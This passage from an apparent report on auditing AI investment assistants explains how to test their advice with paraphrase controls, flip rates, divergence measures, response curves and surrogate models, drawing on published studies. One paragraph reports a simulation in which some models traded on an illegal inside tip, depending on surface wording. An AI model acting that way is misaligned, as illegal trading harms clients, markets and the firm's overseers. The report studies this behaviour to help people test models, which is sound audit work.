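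JSD = ½ Σ P(k) log₂[P(k)/M(k)] + ½ Σ Q(k) log₂[Q(k)/M(k)]

where k runs over the options. It is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 when they have no option in common. If there are only two options, the drop from 95% to 85% gives a JSD of about 0.02. To compare an edit with a paraphrase, the auditor calculates one JSD for each, for every client, and tests whether the edit's is larger on average.

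Neither measure shows which way the advice moved. If the auditor suspects a particular bias, she can use a signed regression:

Δᵢ = β × dᵢ + εᵢ

Δᵢ is the output after the tested edit minus the output after the matched paraphrase. The direction dᵢ is +1 if the edit made the client a woman and −1 if it made the client a man, and εᵢ is the remainder. Suppose changing Kevin to Karen lowers one client's stock allocation by 3 points, and changing Karen to Kevin raises another's by 1. The estimate of β is then the average of −3 and −1, or −2 points for changing the client from a man to a woman. Averaging tends to cancel random changes but not a consistent bias. The auditor should include equal numbers of swaps in each direction, because otherwise a general tendency for any name change to lower the allocation could look like bias.

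| Measure | What it detects | What the auditor needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flip rate | Changes in the final category | Answers only |
| JSD | Changes in the probability of each option | Output probabilities, or many repeats of each prompt |
| Signed regression | A consistent shift in one direction | A number for each answer, or output probabilities if the answers are categories |

If the provider withholds the output probabilities, or the recommendation runs over several paragraphs, the auditor can repeat each prompt and use the share of answers in each category to estimate its probability. But two batches of ten answers to the same prompt will usually differ a little, so the estimated JSD will usually be above zero even when the prompt hasn't changed. To account for this in their comparison with repetition, Yang and colleagues pooled the 20 answers from each pair of prompts, shuffled them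 into two new batches thousands of times, and checked whether the JSD between the original batches was larger than the JSDs between the shuffled ones.

Their simulations suggest that flip rates alone are a weak basis for an audit of this size. They added random shifts of known size to the real outputs for 100 cases. JSD reliably detected moderate shifts, while the flip rate detected them hardly more often than its false-alarm rate of about 5%. An auditor who can't get the probabilities that JSD requires will need many more profiles, or many repeats of each prompt.

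If the assistant recommends a percentage and the auditor has several paraphrases of each profile, she can also split the variation in its answers into three parts. *Brittlebench* (2026), a benchmark of sensitivity to prompts, uses this decomposition:

total variance = variance between cases + variance between wordings of the same case + variance between repeats of the same prompt

Suppose the recommended percentage in stocks has a standard deviation of 12 points between clients, 4 between wordings and 2 between repeats. The variances are 144, 16 and 4, so wording accounts for about 10% of the total. The recommendations from two randomly chosen wordings of the same client's facts would typically differ by √(2 × 16), or about 5.7 percentage points.

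*Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (Huang, Padó and Weeber, 2026) calculated the same three parts for four small open-weight models, which rated their agreement with policy statements from 1 to 7. The rewrites changed only the grammar, for instance by making a sentence passive or starting it with "It is the vaccination certificate that...". For Gemma 3 4B, repeating a prompt typically moved the rating by 0.24 to 0.42 points, and rewriting it moved the rating by 0.63 to 1.23. Switching to a different policy statement changed it by more than 2 points. Rewriting had a smaller effect on the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, at 0.53 to 0.92 points. For these models, content affected the ratings most, followed by wording and then chance.

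### Re-running a medical audit with paraphrases

Yang and colleagues then repeated part of a medical audit. In the original, *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) edited patients' cases to swap or remove the patient's gender, to add hedges such as "maybe" and "sort of", or to add colourful language such as "wow" and "really". Four language models and 36 medical students answered yes or no to three questions: whether the patient could manage at home, whether they should come in, and whether they needed a test, referral or other resource. Gourabathina and colleagues concluded that edits to gender and style influenced the models' answers more than the students'. But the students changed their recommendations more than the models did when an AI-written summary or dialogue replaced the original case.

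The study measured steadiness by mutual information, which is how much the answer to the original case reveals about the answer to the edited one. This can mislead when a model nearly always gives the same answer. A model that orders tests for every patient, before and after the edit, is perfectly steady, yet its mutual information is zero. The models in the study came close to this, recommending extra resources for almost everybody and self-management for almost nobody. Some of the apparent gap between models and clinicians may therefore come from the measure.

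In the new analysis, Yang and colleagues tested the four edits and three questions on two Llama 3.1 models, with 100 cases and a matched paraphrase for each edit. They used five measures, including flip rate, JSD and mutual information, for a total of 120 tests. Because some of 120 tests will look significant by chance, they set a stricter significance threshold than usual (p below about 0.004). Only five results met it, all for colourful language on the smaller model, and none for either gender edit. Colourful language flipped 17 percentage points more of the self-management answers than the paraphrase did.

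They also tried a simpler control, adding the sentence "A family member came with me to the appointment" to each case. Compared with this control, both the hedged and the colourful versions had significant effects on several questions. But the comparison was unfair, because those versions typically changed more than half the tokens while the added sentence changed far fewer. An auditor could therefore find that hedged language has a significant effect or that it doesn't, depending on the control they choose.

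The matched paraphrases did not always change the intended amount of text. For the gender edits, nearly all came within half a point of the target. For edits that changed more than a fifth of the tokens, only 22% came that close, and the rest all changed too little text. This makes the negative results for hedged language more convincing, since larger paraphrases would probably have flipped even more answers, but it makes the positive result for colourful language slightly less convincing.

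The new analysis undermines the explanation that the models were reacting to gender in particular. It does not refute the claim that models changed more than clinicians did, because Yang and colleagues did not give their paraphrases to any clinicians. A negative result with 100 cases also does not rule out a small effect. Paraphrases may change the meaning slightly, especially in medicine, where a word can affect how severe a symptom sounds. That would raise the paraphrase flip rate and make a real effect of the tested edit harder to detect.

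### Checking that the method can find a real effect

A method that nearly always finds no difference might be too weak to detect one, so Yang and colleagues ran a planted control. They again swapped the patient's gender, but this time asked the models, "Is this patient male?" The answers flipped in 87% of cases on the smaller Llama model and 96% on the larger one, at least 84 points more than under the paraphrase. To check for false positives, they asked the same question after making the patient one year older, which should have no effect. On the smaller model, four of the five measures found none, and the fifth found a barely significant one (p = 0.046).

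The gender question is an easy control, so an audit could pass it and still miss a modest bias. For a harder control, a bank can instruct a test copy of the assistant to choose a riskier portfolio for one in ten of the clients called Kevin. If the audit doesn't detect this planted bias, it probably wouldn't detect a natural bias of the same size.

Yang and colleagues found a directional effect of gender in data on occupations. They gave two Qwen3 models 4,472 short biographies of professors and nurses and asked for each person's profession. Changing the person to a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" (the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of "nurse") by 0.52 in the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.49 in the 32-billion-parameter model. If the two answers had been equally likely, a reduction of 0.49 would lower the probability of "professor" from 50% to 38%.

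Few biographies were close to balanced, so the gender swap flipped only 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points more answers than the paraphrase did. In a smaller set of 1,724 biographies, the flip rate for the 8-billion-parameter model was no longer significant (p = 0.093), but the regression result was as clear as before, so an audit based on flips alone could have missed the bias. The bias would matter most for borderline cases, which include many loan and hiring decisions.

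The direction of a change may also matter for another of their negative results. They re-ran DiscrimEval, a benchmark of 70 yes-or-no decisions about people, on the Llama models. Describing the person as Black instead of white raised the log-odds of a yes by 1.00 on average in the larger model. None of the 14 demographic changes they tried had a significantly larger effect than a matched paraphrase, but those tests measured the amount of change and not its direction. A paraphrase that makes a yes more likely in some decisions and less likely in others can produce as much change as a demographic label that makes a yes more likely in most of them, but only the label would systematically favour one group. The result therefore doesn't settle whether the models treat the groups differently.

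### How sensitive are models to wording?

In one simulation, a model runs a trading account for a struggling firm and receives an illegal inside tip. Researchers wrote the scenario in 36 different ways and ran each version 300 times on seven models from 2024 and 2025. For three of the models, surface edits raised the share of runs in which they traded on the tip from zero to between 70 and 88%. Llama 3.3 70B traded on it in 43% of runs when the firm was called Meridian Partners and in 88% when it was called Phoenix Asset Management. The GPT and Claude models refused under every wording.

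With 300 runs per version, random variation between runs of the same prompt can't explain gaps this large, but some of the rewrites changed more than the wording. In one, a tip from "a reliable source" became a tip from "a contact", the announcement was now due tomorrow, and the stock had lost 8% instead of 7%. An auditor who extracted the facts from both versions would reject that paraphrase. The largest gaps are also between the versions that produced the most and least law-abiding responses, out of many, so they are a poor guide to the effect of a typical rewording. These problems are less likely to explain the effect of the firm's name.

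Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the sensitivity to wording in earlier research came from rigid scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates that varied the instructions and answer format but not the questions. A common scoring method compares the probabilities that a model assigns to fixed answer options, so it can mark a model wrong even when the model would have given the right answer in another form. With this scoring, Gemma 2's accuracy on a set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When another model read the full answers and judged whether they were correct, the standard deviation fell to half a point. The rankings of the four open-weight models also became much more consistent across templates, with the average correlation rising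 from 0.30 to 0.92.

This is a serious criticism of studies that use such scoring, and a good reason to check step 5 of the audit by hand. It can't easily explain the trading results, because those measured whether the model made an illegal trade. Hua and colleagues also mostly report average accuracy, which can stay the same while individual answers change. When people checked a sample of the answers, the 12 templates produced either all right or all wrong answers on only 73% of the questions. Even if only one template differed from the rest on each of the remaining questions, two templates picked at random would disagree on 4.5% of all questions.

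*SecJev* (2026), which describes a family of small models for computer-security decisions, shows how changes in individual answers can cancel out in an average. Paraphrasing the questions lowered average accuracy by less than one percentage point but changed between 1.6% and 4.6% of individual answers. For the largest model, accuracy fell from 95% to 89% on one task and rose from 88% to 95% on another, and the net loss across all tasks was one correct answer. An average like that is fine for choosing between vendors, but it doesn't show whether a particular client's recommendation changed.

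Results for newer models are mostly reassuring. Chandak and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 50 medical dilemmas in which doctors could reasonably choose either option. They reworded the phrases that carried the ethical considerations, at five levels of intensity, and ran each version ten times. At every level, fewer than 9% of answers on average departed from the model's usual choice, compared with 3% when they repeated the original wording, and the difference was not statistically significant. Departures rose sharply when they reversed what the patient wanted, so the models' consistency did not come from ignoring the facts.

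The word "significant" needs care here, since 9% would be three times 3%. Chandak and colleagues used a rank-based test, which can miss a difference confined to a few cases. If most dilemmas never flip under either condition and a few flip often, the average can rise substantially without changing the test result much. A bank would want to see the dilemmas that flip often.

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) also reports that five leading models, all trained to reason before answering, were much less sensitive to paraphrase than earlier research had suggested. Turning the reasoning on also made three of the five more consistent when demographic details changed, and none less consistent. More recently, Li and colleagues detected no reliable shift under the mild paraphrases described earlier.

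*Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026) reports much worse results for assistants that look up information before recommending products. When the same prompt was run twice, 50 to 61% of the products recommended in either run appeared in both. After a rewording such as "best CRM" to "top CRM" (customer relationship management software), only 28.8% did. Some of the other pairs, such as "compare top CRM tools" and "which CRM should I use", are arguably different requests. Retrieval probably contributes too, since a small change in a search query can bring back different documents.

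Some kinds of rewording can also have a consistent effect even if the average paraphrase doesn't. Zhang and colleagues found that gain-and-loss phrasing affected all seven models they tested. It still affected three of them, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, when fixed templates were replaced with conversational versions of 32 scenarios. Neutral paraphrases would not have revealed this, so an auditor should separately test any phrasing she has reason to worry about.

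With results this varied, a bank can't rely on a published flip rate, even for the model it uses. The medical dilemmas offered two options and included everything the model needed, whereas a client's message to a bank may leave out half the facts, trigger a search and require a choice among 20 funds.

### When the tested edit does no more than the paraphrase

In the invented audit, changing Karen to Kevin had about the same effect as any other small edit. This doesn't point to sex bias, but the recommendations still depend on wording. Of the bank's 400 clients, 56 got a different portfolio after their file was reworded, and repetition alone accounts for only about 12 of those. Rewording therefore changed the recommendation for about 44 clients, or roughly one in nine, whatever their sex.

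The bank therefore needs two limits, one on the paraphrase flip rate and one on how far the name-change flip rate may exceed it. General instability can also cause differences between groups if they write differently, as the men and women surveyed by Choukhmane and colleagues did.

The 35 clients whose portfolio changed under both edits are a good place to start. Many are probably close to the boundary between two portfolios, where advisers might also disagree, and moving between balanced and growth may do them little harm. A move from cautious to growth because "needs" became "requires" is more serious, and the bank should find out why it happened before anyone else receives that advice.

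## Testing whether changed facts change the recommendation

An assistant that recommends the same portfolio to every client has a paraphrase flip rate of zero, so the audit also has to change the facts. The auditor can start by changing one fact once. With more time, she can vary that fact across its whole range. With even more time, she can vary all the facts together across many clients and fit a statistical model to the recommendations.

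### Changing one fact

The bank's specification requires the 52-year-old's stock allocation to fall by at least 10 percentage points when her horizon drops from 12 years to 2. The auditor sends each version 20 times. Suppose the allocations average 59% and 41%, with a standard deviation of 2 points between repeats of the same prompt. The drop is 18 points, with a standard error of

√(2²/20 + 2²/20) ≈ 0.6

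which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 16.8 to 19.2. The whole interval is above 10, so the assistant passes for this client. The auditor should also send the matched paraphrase, "12 yrs". If that edit alone lowered the allocation by 9 points, the shorter horizon would account for only 9 of the 18, and the pass would become a fail.

In a test of 50 clients, the auditor should report how many passed as well as the average drop in allocation. An average drop of 12 points could mean that every client's allocation fell by about 12, or that half fell by 24 and the rest didn't change.

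*Using GPT-4 for Financial Advice*, an early paper, reports that GPT-4's portfolios reflected the investor's risk tolerance and capacity for risk but were "rather insensitive to the investment horizon". The model would probably have failed this test. The portfolios' historical risk-adjusted performance matched that of a professionally managed benchmark, so a bank that looked only at returns would have missed the problem.

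The change of fact has to be large enough to show up in the answer. When Ross and Lo tested four GPT models without web search, 89 to 100% of the percentages the models gave were multiples of 5, although the prompt didn't call for round numbers. If an assistant rounds like this, it may still recommend 60% when the horizon is cut from 12 years to 11, even though it takes the horizon into account.

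The problem is worse for assistants that choose from a short list of portfolios. *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* (2026) gave GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 the same 1,000 client profiles, five times each, and asked them to choose between portfolios with 30%, 60% and 90% in stocks. To show the effect of single facts, the researchers used a regression to estimate each model's choices for one client they expected to be near a boundary. He was 45, had a moderate risk tolerance and a $300,000 income, and was saving for a retirement 30 years away. The estimated probability of choosing the 90% portfolio was 37% for Gemini, 17% for Claude and 4% for GPT. A change that should make the advice more cautious can barely lower GPT's 4%, so the auditor needs to find borderline clients separately for each model.

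Sometimes a recommendation changes in the wrong direction, which is a different fault from not changing. In the same experiment, GPT and Gemini were much more cautious with money for a child's education than with retirement savings. The education goal multiplied the odds of a riskier portfolio by between 0.05 and 0.18 for those models, but by 2.95 for Claude. The regression held the time horizon fixed, so a difference in horizon can't explain the reversal. A parent can't easily postpone a child's first year at university, which is a reason for caution. However, a bank can fail Claude on this point only if it wrote down the expected direction beforehand.

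### Response curves

A directional test compares two points and gives no information about what happens between them. These two invented assistants both pass it with a drop of 30 points:

| Years until she needs the money | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assistant E | 30% | 36% | 42% | 48% | 54% | 60% |
| Assistant F | 30% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Assistant F recommends the same portfolio to a client who needs her money in 4 years as to one who can wait 12. A response curve reveals this by plotting the average recommendation against several values of one fact, with everything else held fixed. With 50 clients and 20 repeats per client at each value, testing six values takes 6,000 calls, compared with 2,000 for two values.

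The auditor checks whether the curve ever turns the wrong way, how far it moves from one end to the other, and whether it jumps. Jumps aren't always faults. An adviser might reasonably keep all money needed within three years out of stocks, which should produce a jump at three years. But the institution should be able to explain the jump. If a jump appears between two tested values, the auditor can test more values around it.

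*Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* estimates how Claude's recommendations change with a client's age. For the client near the boundary, the probability of the 90% portfolio was about 26% at age 28, 17% at 45 and 5% at 62. The odds fell by about 40% over the first 17 years and by about three-quarters over the next 17. Most of the response to age therefore comes after 45, even though the client still has the same 30-year horizon at 62. Testing only ages 28 and 62 would have shown the fall but not where it happened.

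A chart of advice by age may reflect more than the effect of age. In the simulation by Choukhmane and colleagues, the recommended share in stocks declined after age 45, broadly as economic theory suggests. But the simulated clients' savings and incomes also changed as they grew older, so the decline can't all be attributed to the model's use of age.

### Fitting a surrogate model

Testing every fact this way, for every kind of client, soon becomes expensive. A surrogate model is a simple statistical model that an auditor fits to the assistant's inputs and outputs to estimate which facts drive its recommendations. The method takes four steps:

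1. Generate many profiles in which the facts vary independently, for example by Latin hypercube sampling.
2. Send each profile to the assistant and record the allocation.
3. Fit the surrogate to predict the allocation from the facts, and check its predictions on profiles that it was not fitted to.
4. Calculate how much each fact contributes to the predictions.

Ross and Lo did this with their 1,000 profiles and four models: GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and its smaller versions, Mini and Nano. They grouped the 20 products into seven asset classes and fitted a separate surrogate for each class, trying both ridge regression and a random forest and keeping whichever predicted better. Ridge regression adds up a contribution from each fact and penalises large coefficients. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which repeatedly splits clients, for example by age, into groups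 with similar allocations.

They measured prediction quality by R², the share of the variation in allocations that the surrogate explains. They fitted each surrogate on four-fifths of the profiles and tested it on the other fifth, rotating until every profile had been in a test set, so that a surrogate could not score well just by memorising the data.

In a random forest, a fact's importance is the total reduction in the spread of allocations from all the splits that use it. In a ridge regression, it is the size of the fact's coefficient after all the facts have been put on the same scale. Dividing each importance by the total gives shares s₁, s₂ and so on, which add up to 1. Ross and Lo then define feature concentration as

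FC = Σ sⱼ²

Suppose risk tolerance has a share of 0.80, time horizon 0.10, and age and savings 0.05 each. Then

FC = 0.80² + 0.10² + 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.655

If the four facts were equally important, the score would be 4 × 0.25² = 0.25, the minimum for four facts. If one fact had all the importance, the score would be 1. With ten facts, the minimum is 0.10, so scores from audits with different numbers of facts aren't directly comparable.

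### What drove the GPT models' portfolios

Ross and Lo call the combination of a high R² and a high concentration "heuristic collapse", meaning that the model bases its decision on only one or two of many relevant facts. GPT-4o's stock allocations were the clearest case, with an R² of 0.882 and a concentration of 0.780. Risk tolerance had 88.2% of the importance, and the square of that share is 0.778, so the other facts added almost nothing to the concentration score.

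Their summary gives risk tolerance 57 to 88% of the predictive weight across most of the models. The detailed results for stocks and bonds vary a little more than that:

| Share of importance for risk tolerance | Stocks | Stocks, with web search | Bonds | Bonds, with web search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 88.2% | 80.8% | 74.4% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 68.9% | 61.8% | 57.6% | 54.4% |
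| GPT-5.4 Mini | 53.5% | 62.5% | 38.9% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.3% | 51.1% | 51.9% | 43.1% |

The full GPT-5.4 relied less on any single client characteristic than GPT-4o did. Its cash allocation depended most on the client's liquid assets (a 29.8% share), whereas GPT-4o's depended mostly on risk tolerance (82.4%). Income had little influence on most of the models.

High concentration can also be correct. In GPT-4o's allocations to tax-advantaged accounts, having an education goal accounted for 83.8% of the importance, and the concentration was 0.704. One of the products was a 529 plan, an American account for saving towards education costs, so whether the client is saving for someone's education ought to dominate that decision.

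Requiring web search had mixed effects. For GPT-4o, concentration fell by 65% for cash and 45% for tax-advantaged accounts but barely changed for bonds. Ross and Lo report a 16% increase for stocks, but this looks like a sign error. With risk tolerance at 80.8%, the concentration score can't exceed 0.808² + 0.192² ≈ 0.69, which is below the original 0.780. A 16% decrease would give 0.655, which is within that limit. For GPT-5.4 Mini, search made both stocks and bonds more dependent on risk tolerance.

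R² also fell for most of GPT-4o's asset classes when the model used search. Ross and Lo interpret this as the model drawing on a broader set of client facts. It could equally mean that the search results changed the portfolios for reasons unrelated to the client. To distinguish these explanations, an auditor could submit each profile several times with search on and measure how much the portfolios vary.

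### When the surrogate fits badly

Importance shares add up to 1 even when the surrogate explains little of the variation in the advice. If R² were 0.05, the shares could still be 0.80, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05, giving a concentration of 0.655, but they would describe only 5% of that variation. Ross and Lo warn against drawing strong conclusions from concentration when the fit is poor, and they report R² alongside concentration throughout.

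Variation between answers to the same prompt limits how well a surrogate can fit. If the recommended percentage has a variance of 144 between clients and 4 between repeats, a perfect surrogate fitted to one answer per client would reach an R² of 144/148, about 0.97. A surrogate that reached only 0.60 would be missing something systematic, such as a fact the auditor left out or a rule the surrogate can't represent.

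Even with a good fit, the type of surrogate affects the score. Suppose one fact moves the allocation three times as much as another. In ridge regression, importance is based on the effects themselves, so the facts have 75% and 25% of the importance, for a concentration of 0.625. In a random forest, importance is based on reductions in variance, which depend on squared effects, so the shares are about 90% and 10%, for a concentration of 0.82. An auditor comparing two vendors should therefore use the same type of surrogate for both. If the 88% importance of risk tolerance for GPT-4o came from a forest and a single other fact had the remaining 12%, risk tolerance would have moved the allocation less than three times as much as that other fact.

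### What importance scores leave out

Importance scores measure how much a fact affects the recommendation, but not in which direction. An assistant that recommended more stocks as the horizon got shorter could have exactly the same scores as one that recommended fewer. Claude's reversal on education goals would not show up in a list of importance shares, although it is obvious in the coefficients of a regression.

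The scores also hide interactions, in which the effect of one fact depends on another. Here is an invented assistant that considers the horizon only for aggressive clients:

| | 2 years | 12 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conservative client | 30% | 30% |
| Aggressive client | 30% | 90% |

Ordinary linear regression, fitted to equal numbers of all four types, gives each fact half the importance. It explains two-thirds of the variation, but it predicts that a conservative client's allocation rises from 15% to 45% as her horizon lengthens, when the allocation actually stays the same. A random forest can reproduce the table exactly, but its importance shares would still be about even and would not show which clients the horizon matters for.

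*Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* reports that, in parts of the data, the models always chose the most cautious portfolio for clients whose stated risk tolerance was conservative, so no other fact could raise those clients' allocations. Yet over the whole sample, risk tolerance and time horizon were both dominant influences, and the client's attributes explained most of the variation in all three models' choices. To find cases where one fact overrides the others, an auditor can draw separate response curves for conservative and aggressive clients.

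Correlated facts cause a different problem, because a surrogate may split the importance between them or give most of it to one almost arbitrarily. Even when the auditor chooses the facts independently, any facts calculated from them can be correlated with them. The surrogates fitted by Ross and Lo used liquid assets and the savings rate as well as the listed characteristics, but the published correlations cover only age, income, savings, debt and number of dependents.

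Finally, the importance shares depend on the range of client profiles the auditor chooses. If every profile had a horizon between 15 and 20 years, horizon would look unimportant even if the assistant responded to it perfectly.

### Is it wrong to rely on risk tolerance?

Portfolio theory offers some support for doing so. In a classic model by the economist Robert Merton, an investor divides her money between stocks and a safe asset, and the best share in stocks is

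(expected return on stocks − safe return) / (risk aversion × variance of stock returns)

If stocks return 4 percentage points more than the safe asset and have a standard deviation of 18%, an investor with a risk aversion of 2 should hold about 62% in stocks, and one with a risk aversion of 4 should hold about 31%. The formula does not include age or horizon. Ross and Lo note that Fieberg and colleagues tested 32 language models on 64 investor profiles, found a similar reliance on risk tolerance, and considered it broadly appropriate for this kind of reason.

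But the formula assumes the investor has no future wages and no large bill due on a fixed date, so it leaves out much of a real client's capacity for risk. Her stated tolerance also may not be a good measure of her risk aversion, since people often answer the same question differently when asked again.

Human advisers also rely heavily on risk tolerance, but they seem to use more facts alongside it. Rumpf, Haliassos and colleagues recruited 424 independent financial advisers and 450 members of the public in Germany for *Do Financial Advisors Have Different Beliefs than Lay People?* (2024). Each participant saw five fictional clients, described by 14 characteristics, and recommended how much of each client's retirement savings to put in risky assets. Nobody had a product to sell, so commissions couldn't influence the answers.

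Both groups recommended more risk for clients with higher incomes, more wealth or less debt, and less risk for clients who were older, more risk-averse or new to the stock market. The professionals responded more strongly than the public to age and risk tolerance. When asked which characteristics they considered applicable, 75% of the professionals ticked age, 71% income and 69% risk tolerance. These answers are an imperfect guide to what people used. For example, 42% of the professionals ticked college education, but a client's education had no systematic effect on the recommendations.

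The human advice also depended on factors unrelated to the client, a bias a bank shouldn't want its assistant to copy. Advisers who took more risk with their own money recommended more risk to others, and the professionals' recommendations varied with their own risk tolerance and income. King's Business School likewise reports that the advisers in its comparison projected their own preferences onto clients.

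Choukhmane and colleagues summarise a later paper in which Rumpf and colleagues compared people with language models directly. The models were far more sensitive to risk preferences than people were, and their answers also varied a good deal at random. This supports the finding that language models give risk tolerance unusual weight, but it doesn't show how much weight would be correct. Ross and Lo didn't have human advisers work through their 1,000 profiles, so GPT-4o's concentration score of 0.780 can't be compared with a human score.

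A bank can get a clearer result from counterfactual pairs. It can take the profiles of clients who call themselves aggressive, shorten their horizons to two years or add a house purchase, and check whether the recommended allocation to stocks falls by the required amount. If it does, a large importance share for risk tolerance is probably harmless. If it doesn't, the assistant has failed a requirement the bank set in advance, regardless of its concentration score. The surrogate is most useful for choosing which pairs to test.

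### Reading a fact without using it

All of these experiments used short prompts, in which the client's facts made up much of the text. A deployed assistant may also receive fund documents, earlier messages and search results. A fact that changed the advice in a short prompt may have no effect in a long one.

Liu and Liu (2026), in *Reading Is Not Using*, tested this with the annual reports of 12 American companies. For each company, they wrote a paragraph disclosing a specific risk, such as a loan agreement whose limits the company was close to breaching. They also wrote five neutral paragraphs of the same length to go in the same place. The influence of the disclosure is the model's judgment with the disclosure present minus its average judgment with the neutral paragraphs:

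influence = D(disclosure) − [D(neutral₁) + … + D(neutral₅)] / 5

In the main experiment, D was the probability that the model would answer "sell" when asked whether to buy, hold or sell. Liu and Liu lengthened the document from 2,000 tokens to 128,000 by adding accounting and legal text unrelated to the company, so only the amount of irrelevant text changed. They did this instead of comparing an excerpt with a full report because a full report contains more facts about the company, which could properly change the judgment.

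| Effect on sell probability, in percentage points | 2,000 tokens | 8,000 | 32,000 | 128,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5 9B (base version) | 3.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 10.5 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.6 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 4.7 | 1.8 | −1.2 | −0.3 |

Inserting any paragraph can slightly change a model's output, so the researchers also measured the effect of ten irrelevant paragraphs per company. This provides a baseline for noise, as a matched paraphrase would. At 2,000 tokens, the disclosure affected the main model, Qwen3.5 9B, clearly more than an irrelevant paragraph did (p = 0.025). At 128,000 tokens, the two effects were indistinguishable (p = 0.95).

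In separate calls, Liu and Liu asked the same model what the document said about the risk. It gave the right facts for all 12 companies at every length, and it never reported the disclosure when a neutral paragraph had replaced it. So the model could state exactly how close a company was to breaching its loan agreement, but this had no measurable effect on whether it recommended selling the shares. Their measurements of the model's activations also suggest that it still represented the disclosure at the point in the text where the disclosure appeared.

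A vendor's demonstration can easily fail to test whether a client's facts affect the recommendation. If a banker asks, "When does this client need her money?" and the assistant replies, "In two years," the answer shows only that the model can find the fact in the prompt. To test whether the fact affected the portfolio, the auditor has to change "2 years" to "12 years" in the same long prompt and compare the recommendations.

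Liu and Liu also measured a response curve, using seven versions of each disclosure that ranged from nearly harmless to near-default. In a 2,000-token document, the average sell probability rose by 23 percentage points from the mildest version to the most severe. In a 128,000-token document, it rose by only 4. Given any two versions of a disclosure, the model still gave the more severe one the higher sell probability 93% of the time in the short document and 79% in the long one. A directional test that required only some change in the right direction might therefore pass a model that had almost stopped responding to severity, which is a good reason to set a minimum size for the change.

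Better models coped better with long documents. Qwen3.5 27B responded about as strongly at 128,000 tokens as the main model did at 2,000. For qwen3.8-max, a commercial model, the researchers asked for the probability that the company would default within a year. The disclosure raised it by 6.1 points in the short document and 3.2 in the longest, but with only 12 companies they couldn't rule out that the decline was due to chance (p = 0.20). The model also kept 88% of the range between its answers to the mildest and most severe disclosures. The bank should therefore measure how much the facts affect its own model's answers at its typical prompt length, instead of assuming that they have stopped mattering.

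The main model is also a base model, without the further training that would make it an assistant, so a bank wouldn't deploy it. In the trained version, from 8,000 tokens upwards, the disclosure made a recommendation to sell less likely when the irrelevant text came before the company's material, and more likely when the text came after. Liu and Liu have no explanation for this. An auditor should try the client's facts in more than one position.

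The researchers had written the disclosures themselves, so they also ran an exploratory test on 20 real ones, removing each from the company's report. In excerpts of about 2,000 tokens, the disclosure raised the 27B model's sell probability by 3.7 points, though the confidence interval just included zero. For the 16 clearly bad-news disclosures, the effect was 4.2 points and the interval excluded zero. In the complete reports, the effect averaged 0.0 points across all 20, even though the model retrieved the facts correctly every time. The smaller model did not respond to the real disclosures even in the excerpts.

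### Getting the fact into the decision

Liu and Liu then tried several ways to restore the disclosure's influence on the main model. In the one that worked, they asked the model what the document said about the risk, including the amounts and current status. They then put its answer directly before the investment question and kept the full document in the prompt.

| Procedure | Effect at 2,000 tokens | Effect at 128,000 tokens |
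| --- | --- | --- |
| Read the document and decide | 3.2 points | 0.4 points |
| Restate the key facts, then decide | 12.6 points | 8.5 points |
| Repeat the original paragraph, then decide | 0.2 points | 1.3 points |
| Summarise in sections, then decide from the notes | −0.1 points | −0.1 points |

In a follow-up at 128,000 tokens, a restatement that the researchers wrote from their answer key worked about as well as the model's own. Copying the original paragraph into the same position did very little, so putting the information close to the question was not enough. The successful restatements were short, structured and answered a specific question, but the experiments didn't test these features separately.

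Generic summaries failed because they left out the client's disclosure. The facts were missing in all 24 cases that the researchers checked at 2,000 tokens, and in 21 of 24 at 128,000. The model had used its limited space for items such as revenue, expenses and cash. Many commercial systems summarise long files to save money. A bank that does this should check that the summary keeps each relevant fact, such as "needs $100,000 for a house next year", because the model that chooses the portfolio can't respond to a fact that was left out.

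Extra reasoning also didn't help in qwen3.8-max, the one commercial model on which Liu and Liu tested it. At 128,000 tokens, none of the reasoning settings restored the disclosure's influence. At 2,000 tokens, turning reasoning on reduced its effect from 5.5 percentage points to between 0.7 and 1.9. Other models may behave differently, but a bank shouldn't assume that a more expensive reasoning setting will fix the problem.

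In the short document, the restatement raised the disclosure's effect from 3.2 points to 12.6, and nobody knows which figure is closer to the right response. Asking specifically about a loan agreement may itself suggest that the agreement is important, and an assistant that used to ignore a client's horizon could start to give it too much weight.

For the 52-year-old, the bank could put a short block of facts just before the request for a portfolio: "Horizon: 2 years. Planned withdrawal: $100,000 next year. Risk tolerance: moderate. Debt: $30,000." The block should contain every relevant fact in the specification, since the model may give less weight to facts left out of it. The bank would then need to repeat the directional tests on the new prompt, with both a minimum and a maximum for each change.

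## Testing how far advice moves when the same client answers again

The 52-year-old's file records her risk tolerance as moderate because she once picked "moderate" from a list. The bank can check her savings and debts against statements, but for her risk tolerance it has only her answer. Next month she might pick "conservative" even though nothing in her life has changed, and an assistant that follows her answer exactly would then recommend a different portfolio.

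The directional tests can't reveal this problem, because an assistant does well on them by responding to the new answer. The auditor also needs to know how often real clients change their answers and how far the advice moves when they do, especially since stated risk tolerance strongly influences AI portfolios.

### How steady the answers are

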